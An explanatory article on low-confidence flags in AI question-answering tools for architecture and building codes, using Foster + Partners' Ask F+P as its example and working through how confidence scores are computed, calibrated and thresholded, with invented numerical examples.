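# Low-confidence flags in AI question-answering tools and whether users check the flagged answers

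## What a low-confidence flag is

A low-confidence flag is a visible mark or sentence indicating that all or part of an AI system's answer is uncertain. Developers add these flags to tools that answer professional questions, such as those about building regulations, medical treatment or case law, hoping that users will check the doubtful answers before relying on them. A flag prevents a mistake only if the flagged answer is wrong and someone checks it and finds the error.

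A low-confidence flag would have an obvious use in Ask F+P, an internal tool built by the London architecture practice Foster + Partners. Staff use it to ask questions in ordinary language about the practice's design guides, which were written over several decades, fill many PDFs and tell its architects how to specify and design things. Martha Tsigkari, who heads the practice's applied research and development group, described the tool to the construction trade publication BIMplus in about 2024, when it was in beta and staff throughout the office were using it. Her sample question was which insulation is best for a commercial building. She said the tool searches the guides and provides the best answers "within a level of confidence". It also points to the place in the PDF where the architect can read the original and see how closely it matches the question.

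The phrase "within a level of confidence" could mean that the tool prints a percentage beside each answer, or that it withholds any passage whose hidden score falls below a cut-off. There may also be no score, and Tsigkari may have meant only that the answers are usually good. An architect could tell a strong answer from a weak one only if the tool showed a percentage or some other visible mark. RIBA Journal, the magazine of the Royal Institute of British Architects, used the same phrase in its report of a roundtable that Tsigkari attended and added no detail, so both accounts appear to rest on her description alone. Neither account explains how the tool computes its confidence, what staff see on the screen, or what they are supposed to do when confidence is low, and neither gives a figure for how often they open the PDF.

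The tool's later history is hard to trace. In January 2026, Foster + Partners' *Applied R+D*, the research group's web page, still had an entry for a search application over the design guidelines. The entry, which may be much older, describes the application as "a demonstration" of what the technology could do, and mentions neither the name Ask F+P nor confidence. The practice's plans had meanwhile expanded well beyond the guides. AECbytes' *WA100 Live 2024 Webinar* (2024) reported that the practice was building knowledge bases of millions of company documents, in which staff could search for designs, models and details as well as text. AEC Magazine's *Seven things we learnt at NXT BLD 2026* (2026) reported that by 2026 it was rebuilding all its software around sixty years of recorded design knowledge. Dezeen's *Big-name studios encouraging architects to use AI* lists it among the studios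 with in-house AI systems, and quotes its leads on a formal AI policy that safeguards data, confidentiality and intellectual property. None of these reports names Ask F+P, so it may have been absorbed into a larger system, renamed or dropped.

Tsigkari and Tarabishy, who helped build the tool and work together in the research group, argue in a comment piece for the magazine *Building* that without systems for verification, AI will lead architects to make more errors, and make them faster. They do not discuss how a tool should tell its user which answers to verify.

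### How these tools produce an answer

Tsigkari's description fits retrieval-augmented generation, although she does not use the term. In this design, the system first finds passages in a document collection, and a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) then writes the answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of the PDFs and cuts it into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. A program called an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the vectors in a database, along with the file and page each chunk came from.

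When an architect types a question, the embedding model also turns it into a vector, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Tsigkari calls this semantic search. Unlike a keyword search, it can match a question about insulation to a passage on heat loss through walls that never uses the word. Some systems then re-rank the results with a slower, more thorough model. The software inserts the question and the best few chunks into a prepared instruction, roughly "answer this from the following passages", and the language model writes the reply. The database stores each chunk's file and page, so the software can link the reply to its source.

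The International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, built its AI Navigator on this pattern. Joan O'Neil, a council executive, says in PHCPPros, a trade publication for plumbing and heating engineers, that the tool draws only on a vector database of the council's own material. She calls this a "closed loop". The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald also uses vector search on curated internal knowledge in its staff assistant, EMMA, according to Microsoft, which supplies the search software.

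A closed collection keeps stray web pages out of the search results, but the answer can still be wrong. A question about insulating a hospital may very closely match a passage about insulating offices, and the language model can misstate even the right passage. The closeness of the match, which the software has to compute anyway, therefore differs from the chance that the answer is correct, and a "level of confidence" might refer to either.

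### The terms, with a worked example

A *confidence score* is a number the system assigns to an answer to estimate how likely it is to be right. The *threshold* is the score below which an answer gets a flag. Suppose an office asks a tool 200 questions and 20 of the answers are wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, the tool flags 30 answers, of which 12 are wrong and 18 are right. The 8 wrong answers without a flag are *missed errors*, and the 18 flags on right answers are *false flags*.

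Moving the threshold trades missed errors for false flags, or the reverse. If the office raises it to 0.9, every flagged answer stays flagged and some others gain a flag, so missed errors can't increase and false flags can't decrease. A wrong answer with a high score will still go unflagged unless the office sets the threshold high enough to flag nearly everything.

The system could also decline to answer the 30 doubtful questions, which is called *abstention*. This would withhold 12 wrong answers from the office, but also 18 right ones. A flag is milder because it leaves the answer visible and lets the reader decide whether to rely on it.

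*Verification* means checking an answer against something other than the tool's own statement, such as a colleague or the source text, including a page the tool cites. Asking the tool whether it is sure does not count. *Over-reliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. An architect who checks a flagged answer, finds it right and uses it has lost a few minutes but has not under-relied on the tool. A false flag therefore does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, but checking the answer still takes time.

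### The five links between a flag and a prevented error

For a flag to stop a wrong answer from reaching a drawing or a specification, five things have to happen in order:

1. The score is low when the answer is wrong.
2. The flag appears with the answer.
3. The reader notices the flag and understands it.
4. The reader checks the answer.
5. The check finds the error.

A tool might recommend an insulation board for a tower when the architecture practice's guides rule that board out above a certain height. The tool may give the answer a high confidence score and so not flag it. It may compute a low score but not display it, or a colleague may paste the answer into an email without the flag. An architect who does see an amber dot may take it for decoration, or may understand it but have a deadline in an hour and no time to check. An architect who opens the cited page may find the board recommended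 there, as the tool reported, because the height restriction is in a different guide.

The arithmetic of such a chain is unforgiving. The share of wrong answers that the flag stops is a product,

P(stopped | wrong) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the share of cases that get through that step among those that got through all the steps before it. In the invented office, 12 of the 20 wrong answers have low scores, and the screen shows a flag on all 12. Say that readers notice and understand 9 of those flags, check 6 of the 9 answers, and find the error in 4 of the 6. The flag has then stopped 4 wrong answers out of 20, or 20%, although no single step did worse than 60%. Replace the score with a perfect one that picks out all 20 wrong answers, leave the readers as they are, and the result is still only between 6 and 7. Replace the readers with perfect ones and keep the original score,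 and it is 12.

Some architects would have opened the PDF without a flag. If they would have caught 1 of those 4 errors anyway, the flag accounts for only 3 of the catches. Measuring its effect therefore requires a comparison with people who saw the same answers without flags. The steps also affect one another. A higher threshold flags more wrong answers but also more correct ones, and people who keep opening the source and finding nothing wrong may open it less often.

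### Flags, standing notices and citations

Many AI products show a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" on every screen. The notice appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, as a flag does. In the invented office, 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 10%. Of the 30 flagged answers, 12 are wrong (40%), compared with 8 of the 170 unflagged answers (a little under 5%). An architect with time to check 30 answers would find 12 errors by checking the flagged ones. With only the standing notice, the architect would have to pick answers at random and would find about 3.

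A standing notice may still make people more careful in general, and it may matter if someone later asks whether users were warned. But it cannot show users which answers to check. Flags can have the same problem if the confidence threshold is so high that nearly every answer carries one.

A citation that links to the clause or page makes an answer quicker to verify, which helps with the fourth step in the chain. But tools that cite sources generally do so for every answer, so users can't tell from a citation which answers most need checking.

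### What current building-code assistants show

Judging by product pages and launch announcements, citations are common in tools for building design, and marks of confidence are rare. These sources show which features a company advertises, but they are poor evidence of how well the features work, and they may leave some features out.

UpCodes, an American company with a large online library of building codes, advertises that every answer from its Copilot links to the exact section of the adopted code, the version a state or city has made law. The company's page has accuracy figures but no mention of a confidence mark on individual answers or a standing notice. The International Code Council's Navigator, as O'Neil describes it, brings up the relevant code section and will summarise or explain it on request. She adds a general caution that AI does not replace trained judgment and that a person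 should verify the information. This is what a standing notice would say, though it may not appear in the tool itself, and she mentions no mark for particular answers.

In-house tools look much the same from outside. BDP, another British architecture practice, has an assistant named ChatBDP that searches the practice's own knowledge. RIBA Journal reported that staff who ask it a question get a summary of a couple of A4 pages and direct access to the source documents.

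Among regulations assistants, the nearest thing to a low-confidence flag is in Regulations Research, a tool from the software company Tektome that answers questions about British building regulations, standards and planning policy. The tool sets out its reasoning as a decision tree, shows whether each condition is confirmed, provisional, in need of verification or impossible to determine, and highlights the sentence or clause on which the answer rests. These marks are more specific than a flag on a whole answer, because an architect can see which step is in doubt. But the reason for the doubt is unclear. A condition might be provisional because a clause is hard for the software to interpret, in which case the architect would read the clause, or because nobody has yet fixed the height of the building, in which case the architect would ask the design team. Tektome's announcement suggests that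 at least some of the doubt comes from unsettled designs, since the company promises that the tool will separate what applies now from what may apply later as the design develops. Marking a condition as impossible to determine comes close to abstaining on that step.

Outside building design, Sphere Partners' *Enterprise RAG search that respects every permission* advertises a general product for searching company documents that gives citations and a confidence score with every answer. A score alone is not a flag, because the vendor leaves the reader to decide whether a score such as 0.74 is a reason to open the document. The reader can't decide that sensibly without knowing how the software calculated the score.

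## How a system estimates its confidence

A question-answering tool can calculate a confidence score in several ways. It may use the probabilities that the language model computes as it writes, or prompt the model to write a score. It may also compare several answers to the same question, analyse the model's internal activity, examine the retrieved passages, or use a second model to grade the first. These methods detect different kinds of uncertainty, so two tools that both show a score of 0.74 may give a user different reasons to check the source.

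### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text that often run to three or four characters. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products quickly become tiny, so software usually adds up logarithms instead:

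log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

An answer's *log-probability*, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. To correct for length, developers divide the sum by the number of tokens and take the exponential of the result. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. *EVADE* (2026), a medical diagnosis system, computes one of its confidence scores this way. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also average over length, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification despite some success.

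The same arithmetic works for single words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, wanted to shade doubtful words red, so they averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word and computed

uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean log-probability).

Suppose a tool recommends polyisocyanurate, a rigid foam insulation, and the model writes the word as three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean of their natural logarithms is −0.358, and the exponential of that is 0.70, so the word gets an uncertainty score of 0.30. But the model's probability of writing the whole word was only 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.34. The model chose between this foam and other materials at the first token, and the other two followed almost automatically, so including them in the average dilutes the doubt about the material. Averaging over a full sentence dilutes it further,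 since most of the words in "the guides recommend polyisocyanurate for this wall" have nothing to do with which insulation to buy.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Their main weakness is that they apply to a particular wording rather than to its meaning. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which split the probability of one answer, so each wording looks less certain than the answer is. High probabilities can also mislead, since a model that copies the name of a board from the wrong passage may well assign them to every token.

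In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed a variant called P(True), which does not score the wording of the answer. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the software lists several sampled answers, prompts the model to mark the main one as (a) true or (b) false, and records the probability of the token "a". Farquhar and colleagues included up to 20 marked examples in the prompt, so this version needs some questions with known answers.

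### Stated confidence

Developers can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the reply. Tian and colleagues helped establish this approach in 2023 with *Just Ask for Calibration*. One prompt in *Value of Information* (2026) calls for a diagnosis and a confidence from 1 to 100, and defines 1–20 as "extremely uncertain" and 81–100 as "very strong evidence". Villavicencio and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini give a percentage for its whole answer. For another display, they split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

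The percentage is itself generated text, though. A model produces "82%" in the same way as it produces "mineral wool", and the software has not counted how often answers of this kind turn out to be right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that the number may reflect a style of communication the model learned in training, and that it can change with the wording of the prompt. *EVADE* does not rely on stated confidence alone, because medical models tend to overstate it. The system blends it with the token score:

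c = λ × stated confidence + (1 − λ) × token confidence

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the developers choose it using a separate set of cases. With λ at 0.3, a stated confidence of 0.95 and a token confidence of 0.60 give a blend of about 0.71.

Other developers have tried to improve confidence estimates by changing the prompt. Wang and Zhang describe prompts that have the model reason before giving its confidence, and prompts that request several candidate answers with a probability for each. In one version, the probabilities must add up to 1 and the list must include "none of the above". For the insulation question, the reply might be mineral wool 0.62, phenolic foam 0.20, polyisocyanurate 0.08 and none of the above 0.10. The "none of the above" option is useful in a tool with a closed collection, since the guides may not cover the wall in question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025)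 changes the training as well as the prompt, so that the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number.

Answers can also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure", which software must convert to numbers before it can apply a threshold. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a converter in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four language models write 40,000 sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate how confident a sample of 10,000 sounded, from 0 to 100. After discarding unreliable ratings, they kept 1,622 sentences for testing. The converter, a small model trained on other human ratings, had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points against the average rating, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a prompt. It needs little enough computation to run on every answer, but it measures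 how confident a sentence sounds to people, not whether the sentence is correct.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts with a confidence score and chooses wording to match. The software computes the score by any of several methods and corrects it against answers already marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedging phrases that language models have rated as conveying about that level of confidence, and a model rewrites the answer with those phrases. A "probably" in the rewritten answer therefore reflects a corrected score, while one in an ordinary reply may just be the model's usual phrasing.

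### Agreement among repeated answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If ten attempts name ten different insulation boards, any one of them is a poor basis for a specification. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such arbitrary errors *confabulations*. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links confabulations to training that rewards a fluent answer over declining to answer.

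Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to measure this kind of instability, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it a year later. It has three steps:

1. The software puts the question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A separate language model makes these comparisons.
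3. It computes the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k.

Suppose seven of the ten answers recommend mineral wool, two phenolic foam and one polyisocyanurate. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten that all differ in meaning would give ln 10, or 2.30. This discrete version of the method only counts answers. The full version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

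Entropy is awkward to show beside an answer because it can be lower even when the most common answer has less support. An even split between two boards has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 of the example, although each board has only half the answers and the leading board in the example has seven tenths. Entropy also describes the question rather than any one answer. Tools often generate the answer they display separately, with less randomness, and if that answer were phenolic foam, the entropy would still be 0.80. A tool can instead show the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, which is 0.7 for mineral wool and 0.2 for phenolic foam. Yeh and colleagues base one of their scores on the size of the largest group, which also gives 0.7 here.

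The result depends heavily on the grouping. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Both were right, but the software put them in separate groups and reported high entropy. The reverse error, putting different answers in the same group, is more worrying in building work. Some methods replace the entailment test with the cosine similarity of the answers' embedding vectors, and "a 30-minute fire door" and "a 60-minute fire door" may have very similar vectors. Wang and Zhang make the general point that answers with similar meanings can still differ in crucial details.

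Long answers are harder to compare because two good paragraphs may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each long answer into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those three and the original claim, and averaged the results across each claim's questions. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares each sentence of the displayed answer with other sampled answers and averages the probability that they contradict it. With either method, a tool can flag one sentence instead of the whole reply.

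Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer. To group the samples, the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, which means checking between 9 and 45 pairs, each in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that semantic entropy does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes may be common in a retrieval tool, since all ten samples come from the same passages. If the software has found the wrong guide, the answers may agree because they all repeat it. The original experiments provide little evidence about this problem because Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages from the models, which made too few errors to study when they had the passages.

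### Classifiers trained on internal states

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. The list at the last layer, the *final hidden state*, can serve as the input to a small classifier. A developer collects questions with known answers, records the hidden state h for each, marks whether the model answered correctly, and fits a formula such as

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b),

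where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting process finds the weights w and the constant b. Farquhar and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for comparison with semantic entropy, with 400 training questions from each dataset. They took the idea from Kadavath and colleagues, who had retrained an entire language model to predict whether it would answer correctly.

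Once trained, the classifier adds almost no computation to each answer. It can also detect errors that the model makes consistently, if the training set contains similar errors. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. A classifier trained on questions about façades might therefore do badly on drainage, so an architecture practice would want to train it on questions about the practice's own guides.

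In 2024, Kossen and colleagues reduced the need for answers marked correct or incorrect. Their *semantic entropy probes* predict a question's semantic entropy from the model's hidden state, so the developer needs repeated sampling only to prepare the training data. A probe can miss the same errors as semantic entropy itself, since a consistent mistake has low entropy in the training data too.

### Evidence from the retrieved passages

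In a retrieval tool, the passages provide evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour. The signal that needs the least extra computation is the similarity score, which the search has already produced. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) describes a typical system that retrieves 200 candidate chunks and keeps the best 5. Such a system returns five chunks even when the collection contains no answer, so a tool that uses similarity to estimate confidence must at least use the scores' values as well as their order.

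High values are not enough either. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses a question about the error code 404, supposedly named after a room in a famous laboratory. A passage explaining that error 404 means a web page is missing is closely related to the question but does not name the laboratory, so a model that answers "CERN" did not get the answer from that passage.

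Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this difference into a test in *Sufficient Context*. Retrieved passages are *sufficient* context for a question if some answer to it is plausible given the information in them. The passages may have to be combined. In one of their examples, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born, but the context is sufficient if other passages establish that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Contradictory or inconclusive passages fail the test unless they contain enough information to resolve the conflict.

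A language model can apply this definition before the tool writes its answer. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. The test requires one more model call, with the passages as input. It does not check whether the passages are correct. If a superseded guide recommends a board for towers, the context is sufficient but the answer may be wrong.

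The leading models that Joren and colleagues studied still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, sometimes because a partial passage filled a gap in what they had learned in training. Flagging every such answer would therefore produce many false flags. But insufficient passages can also increase errors. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to predict wrong answers from both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence.

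A different test, run after the tool has written its reply, checks whether the cited passage supports the answer. The software splits the reply into claims and uses a *natural language inference* model to classify whether the passage entails, contradicts or is neutral towards each one. If the passage reads "use mineral wool in office walls" and the reply reads "use mineral wool in hospital walls", the model should not find entailment. A context that entails an answer is also sufficient for the question, as Joren and colleagues explain, but a sufficient context need not entail the answer the tool gave. A support check can therefore catch an answer based on a misreading of the right page, which a sufficiency test would miss.

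Some systems put such tests into a separate *retrieval-confidence layer*, a program that sits between the search and the language model. Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, designed one for writing software inside companies, where a model needs to use private functions that never appeared in its training data. The layer first lists the functions that the new code is likely to need, working from a map of which parts of the existing code call which others. Coverage is the fraction of those functions that appear in the retrieved text, and novelty is an estimate of how unfamiliar the missing ones are to the model. The score is

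C = coverage × (1 − novelty).

If four of five needed functions are present and the missing one has a novelty of 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If the missing one has a common name and a novelty of 0.1, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. When the score falls below a threshold, the layer searches again for the missing functions. If the score is still too low after a set number of attempts, the tool writes the code anyway and labels it low-confidence for human review.

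Ravuri averages novelty over only the missing functions, so one very unfamiliar missing function brings the score close to zero even if the search found the other 49 of 50. This may be right for code, since a single invented function can stop a program from working. There is very little evidence for the design, because Ravuri tested it on only nine requests in a codebase of 16 functions, and only three requests triggered a second search. Part of the novelty estimate also comes from a language model's assessment of its own familiarity, which Ravuri acknowledges is circular. A version for building guides would need something to replace the map of function calls. Cross-references between clauses might work, but they would not reveal a height restriction in another guide if no clause mentions it.

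### A second model as judge

Several of these methods use another model for a narrow job, such as deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. A developer can also have a second model grade the answer, given the question and perhaps the passages. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) applies this to sentences of evidence from medical studies. A model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well it meets a question's requirements, and labels it correct, incorrect or uncertain. The uncertain sentences go through a second prompt for closer analysis, so only they need extra computation.

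*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes a system in which four copies of a model, each prompted to act as a different medical specialist, answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. For each explanation, the system writes four questions about its key factual claims and answers them twice, once with the explanation in view and once without it. Mismatches between the two sets of answers reduce that specialist's confidence, and the reduction is larger when the initial confidence was high. The comparison is crude because it measures how many words two answers share after removing very common words, and many standard lists of common words include "not". With such a list, "combustible boards are permitted" and "combustible boards are not permitted" would count as identical.

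Using a judge model adds at least one model call, and more computation if the judge reads long passages. The judge may have learned the same misconceptions as the first model, particularly if the same company made both. If it grades an answer without a source, the grade is only another stated confidence. Giving it the source passages helps catch misreadings, but if the passages come from a superseded guide, both models would rely on outdated information.

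### Doubt about wording, doubt about fact and lack of evidence

These scores can differ for the same answer even when they all work correctly. Suppose an architect asks for the minimum width of a corridor. If the model splits its probability between "1,200 mm" and "1.2 metres", the token probabilities are low, but semantic entropy should be zero once the software groups the two. The uncertainty is only about wording, so the architect doesn't need to check the answer. If the samples vary between 1,200 mm and 1,500 mm, the uncertainty is about fact, and the architect should read the cited clause. The passages might also contain no corridor width at all, while the model supplies 1,200 mm from its training every time and with high probability. Only a test of whether the passages support the answer would detect this. The cited page would not settle the matter, so the architect would have to look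 in another guide or ask a colleague.

*An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the same objection to entropy and likelihood scores in general, arguing that a model can continue a text with high statistical confidence and still produce an invalid explanation.

The question itself can also distort a score. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third was ambiguous because it lacked a necessary detail. The researchers tested 16 scoring methods on five models. Uncertainty scores rose when several answers were acceptable, even if the model had given one of them. When the question was ambiguous, the scores stayed below those for ordinary wrong answers, because the models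 usually settled on one interpretation and almost never asked for the missing detail.

If a question has N equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of ln N. Tsigkari's sample question, which insulation is best for a commercial building, might have four acceptable answers. The semantic entropy would then be about ln 4, or 1.39, well above the 0.80 of the earlier example, where up to three answers in ten were wrong. The tool might therefore flag answers that are good for a low office. The question is also ambiguous because it leaves out the building's height. A model that assumes a low building could give the same answer ten times and score an entropy of zero. If the building is a tower, that answer could be bad, and the tool might not flag it.

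### When the provider hides token probabilities

Most companies that build question-answering tools rent a language model from a provider and access it over the internet. Wang and Zhang report that many commercial services withhold both token probabilities and hidden states, though Villavicencio and colleagues obtained token probabilities from gpt-4o-mini. Providers can also change their policies. OpenAI did not release token probabilities for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but had begun to do so by the time their paper was published.

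| Method | What the software needs | Available without token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level and word-level token scores | The probability of each token | No |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | Approximately, by repeating the true-or-false prompt and counting replies |
| Stated confidence, as a number or a hedge | The text of the reply | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Several replies and a model to group them | Yes, in the version that counts answers |
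| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internal numbers | Rarely, since providers that hide one usually hide both |
| Similarity, sufficiency and support | The question, the passages and, for support, the reply | Yes |
| Second model as judge | The text of the question and reply | Yes |

A practice that runs an open model on its own computers can use every method in the table. If it rents a model without access to the probabilities, it loses the cheapest score that doesn't depend on the model's statements about itself. It then has to pay for extra calls or rely on similarity and stated confidence.

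### From raw scores to a threshold

An entropy of 0.80, a cosine of 0.74 and a stated confidence of 90% are on different scales, and none of them is necessarily the probability that the answer is right. Developers can convert a score into an estimate of that probability if they have a set of answers already marked right or wrong. One common method, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers, w and b, to those answers. Yeh and colleagues use it in the form

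corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(confidence) + b),

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ reverses it. If the fit gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.3, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.69. As long as w is positive, the correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It can make a boastful score more honest, but if the score ranked a wrong answer above a right one, the corrected score will too.

Changing the order takes additional information, so many recent systems combine several scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes CoCoA, which combines the model's token probabilities with the consistency of its sampled answers. According to *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), companies rarely deploy a model without first testing it on marked answers. Its method uses those answers to train a classifier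 that merges several scores into one probability. For an architecture practice, the main task would be marking the answers. Someone who knows the guides would have to judge a few hundred, and might have to do so again when the practice changes its model or revises the guides.

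## How well flags separate wrong answers from right ones

A practice can measure how well a flag separates wrong answers from right ones by running the tool on questions with known answers and counting how many of each it flags. If the invented office asks 1,000 questions instead of 200 and the proportions stay the same, 100 of the answers are wrong. The flag appears on 60 of those and on 90 of the 900 right answers, which leaves 40 errors among the 850 unflagged answers.

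*Recall* is the share of wrong answers that get a flag, here 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 60 of 150, or 40%. The *false-flag rate* is the share of right answers that get a flag, here 10%.

Precision falls as a tool improves because there are fewer wrong answers to flag, even if its confidence score identifies them as well as before. A better tool might get only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong. With the same recall and false-flag rate, it would flag 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, a precision of 11%.

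### Moving the threshold

The invented figures below show the same 1,000 answers at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Flags | Errors caught | False flags | Precision | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 70 of 950 (7.4%) |
| Original | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |
| Higher | 400 | 85 | 315 | 21% | 15 of 600 (2.5%) |

Going from the original threshold to the lower one removes 100 flags, 30 of which marked errors. Going from the original to the higher one adds 250 flags but catches only 25 more errors. Users would have to check about ten of the added flags to find each error, compared with about three of the removed flags.

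Researchers usually compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold, using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-flag rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a random right answer, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.82.

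A *risk-coverage curve* shows the same trade-off by plotting the error rate among unflagged answers (risk) against the share of answers left unflagged (coverage). In the example, risk is 10% at full coverage, 4.7% at 85% and 2.5% at 60%. With a good score, risk keeps falling as coverage shrinks. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses a related curve, of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and notes that the area under it depends on the model's overall accuracy, while AUROC does not. AUROC is therefore fairer for comparing two scores, but a practice choosing between two whole tools would care more about the curve.

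### Why a calibrated score can still make a poor flag

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Software sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

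Suppose confidence averages 0.98 for the 850 unflagged answers and 0.70 for the 150 flagged answers. Their accuracies are 0.953 and 0.60. Treating each group as one confidence band, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.85 × 0.027 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.04.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does not require grouping answers into bands of confidence. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so a model can score well partly because its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

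Suppose the tool in the example gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Since 90% of the answers are right, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. Badly calibrated scores, on the other hand, can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If every right answer scores 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, a threshold of 0.515 flags all the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

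In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four small open models write programs, tested the programs, and compared the results with the models' token probabilities. One model, CodeLlama, passed the tests on 46% of a set of introductory problems, but its average token confidence was above 0.9 for both passing and failing programs. Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence scores using two numbers fitted to marked answers, cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. Giving every program a confidence of 46% would produce the same score (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248). The corrected scores matched how often the model failed overall but contained almost no information about which programs had failed.

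*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a dataset on which semantic entropy ranked answers slightly better than sequence probability did (AUROC of 0.70 against 0.68) but had a larger calibration error (0.66 against 0.52). A developer who chose the score with the lower calibration error would have had a slightly worse flag.

An average calibration error can also hide differences at the confidence levels that matter for flagging. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the same ECE, 0.12, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on proof tasks. But at the highest confidence level, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.12 for Gemini. If a tool flagged every answer below that level, GPT-5.2's unflagged answers would be correct about as often as their stated confidence implied. At other levels,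 the gap reached 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini.

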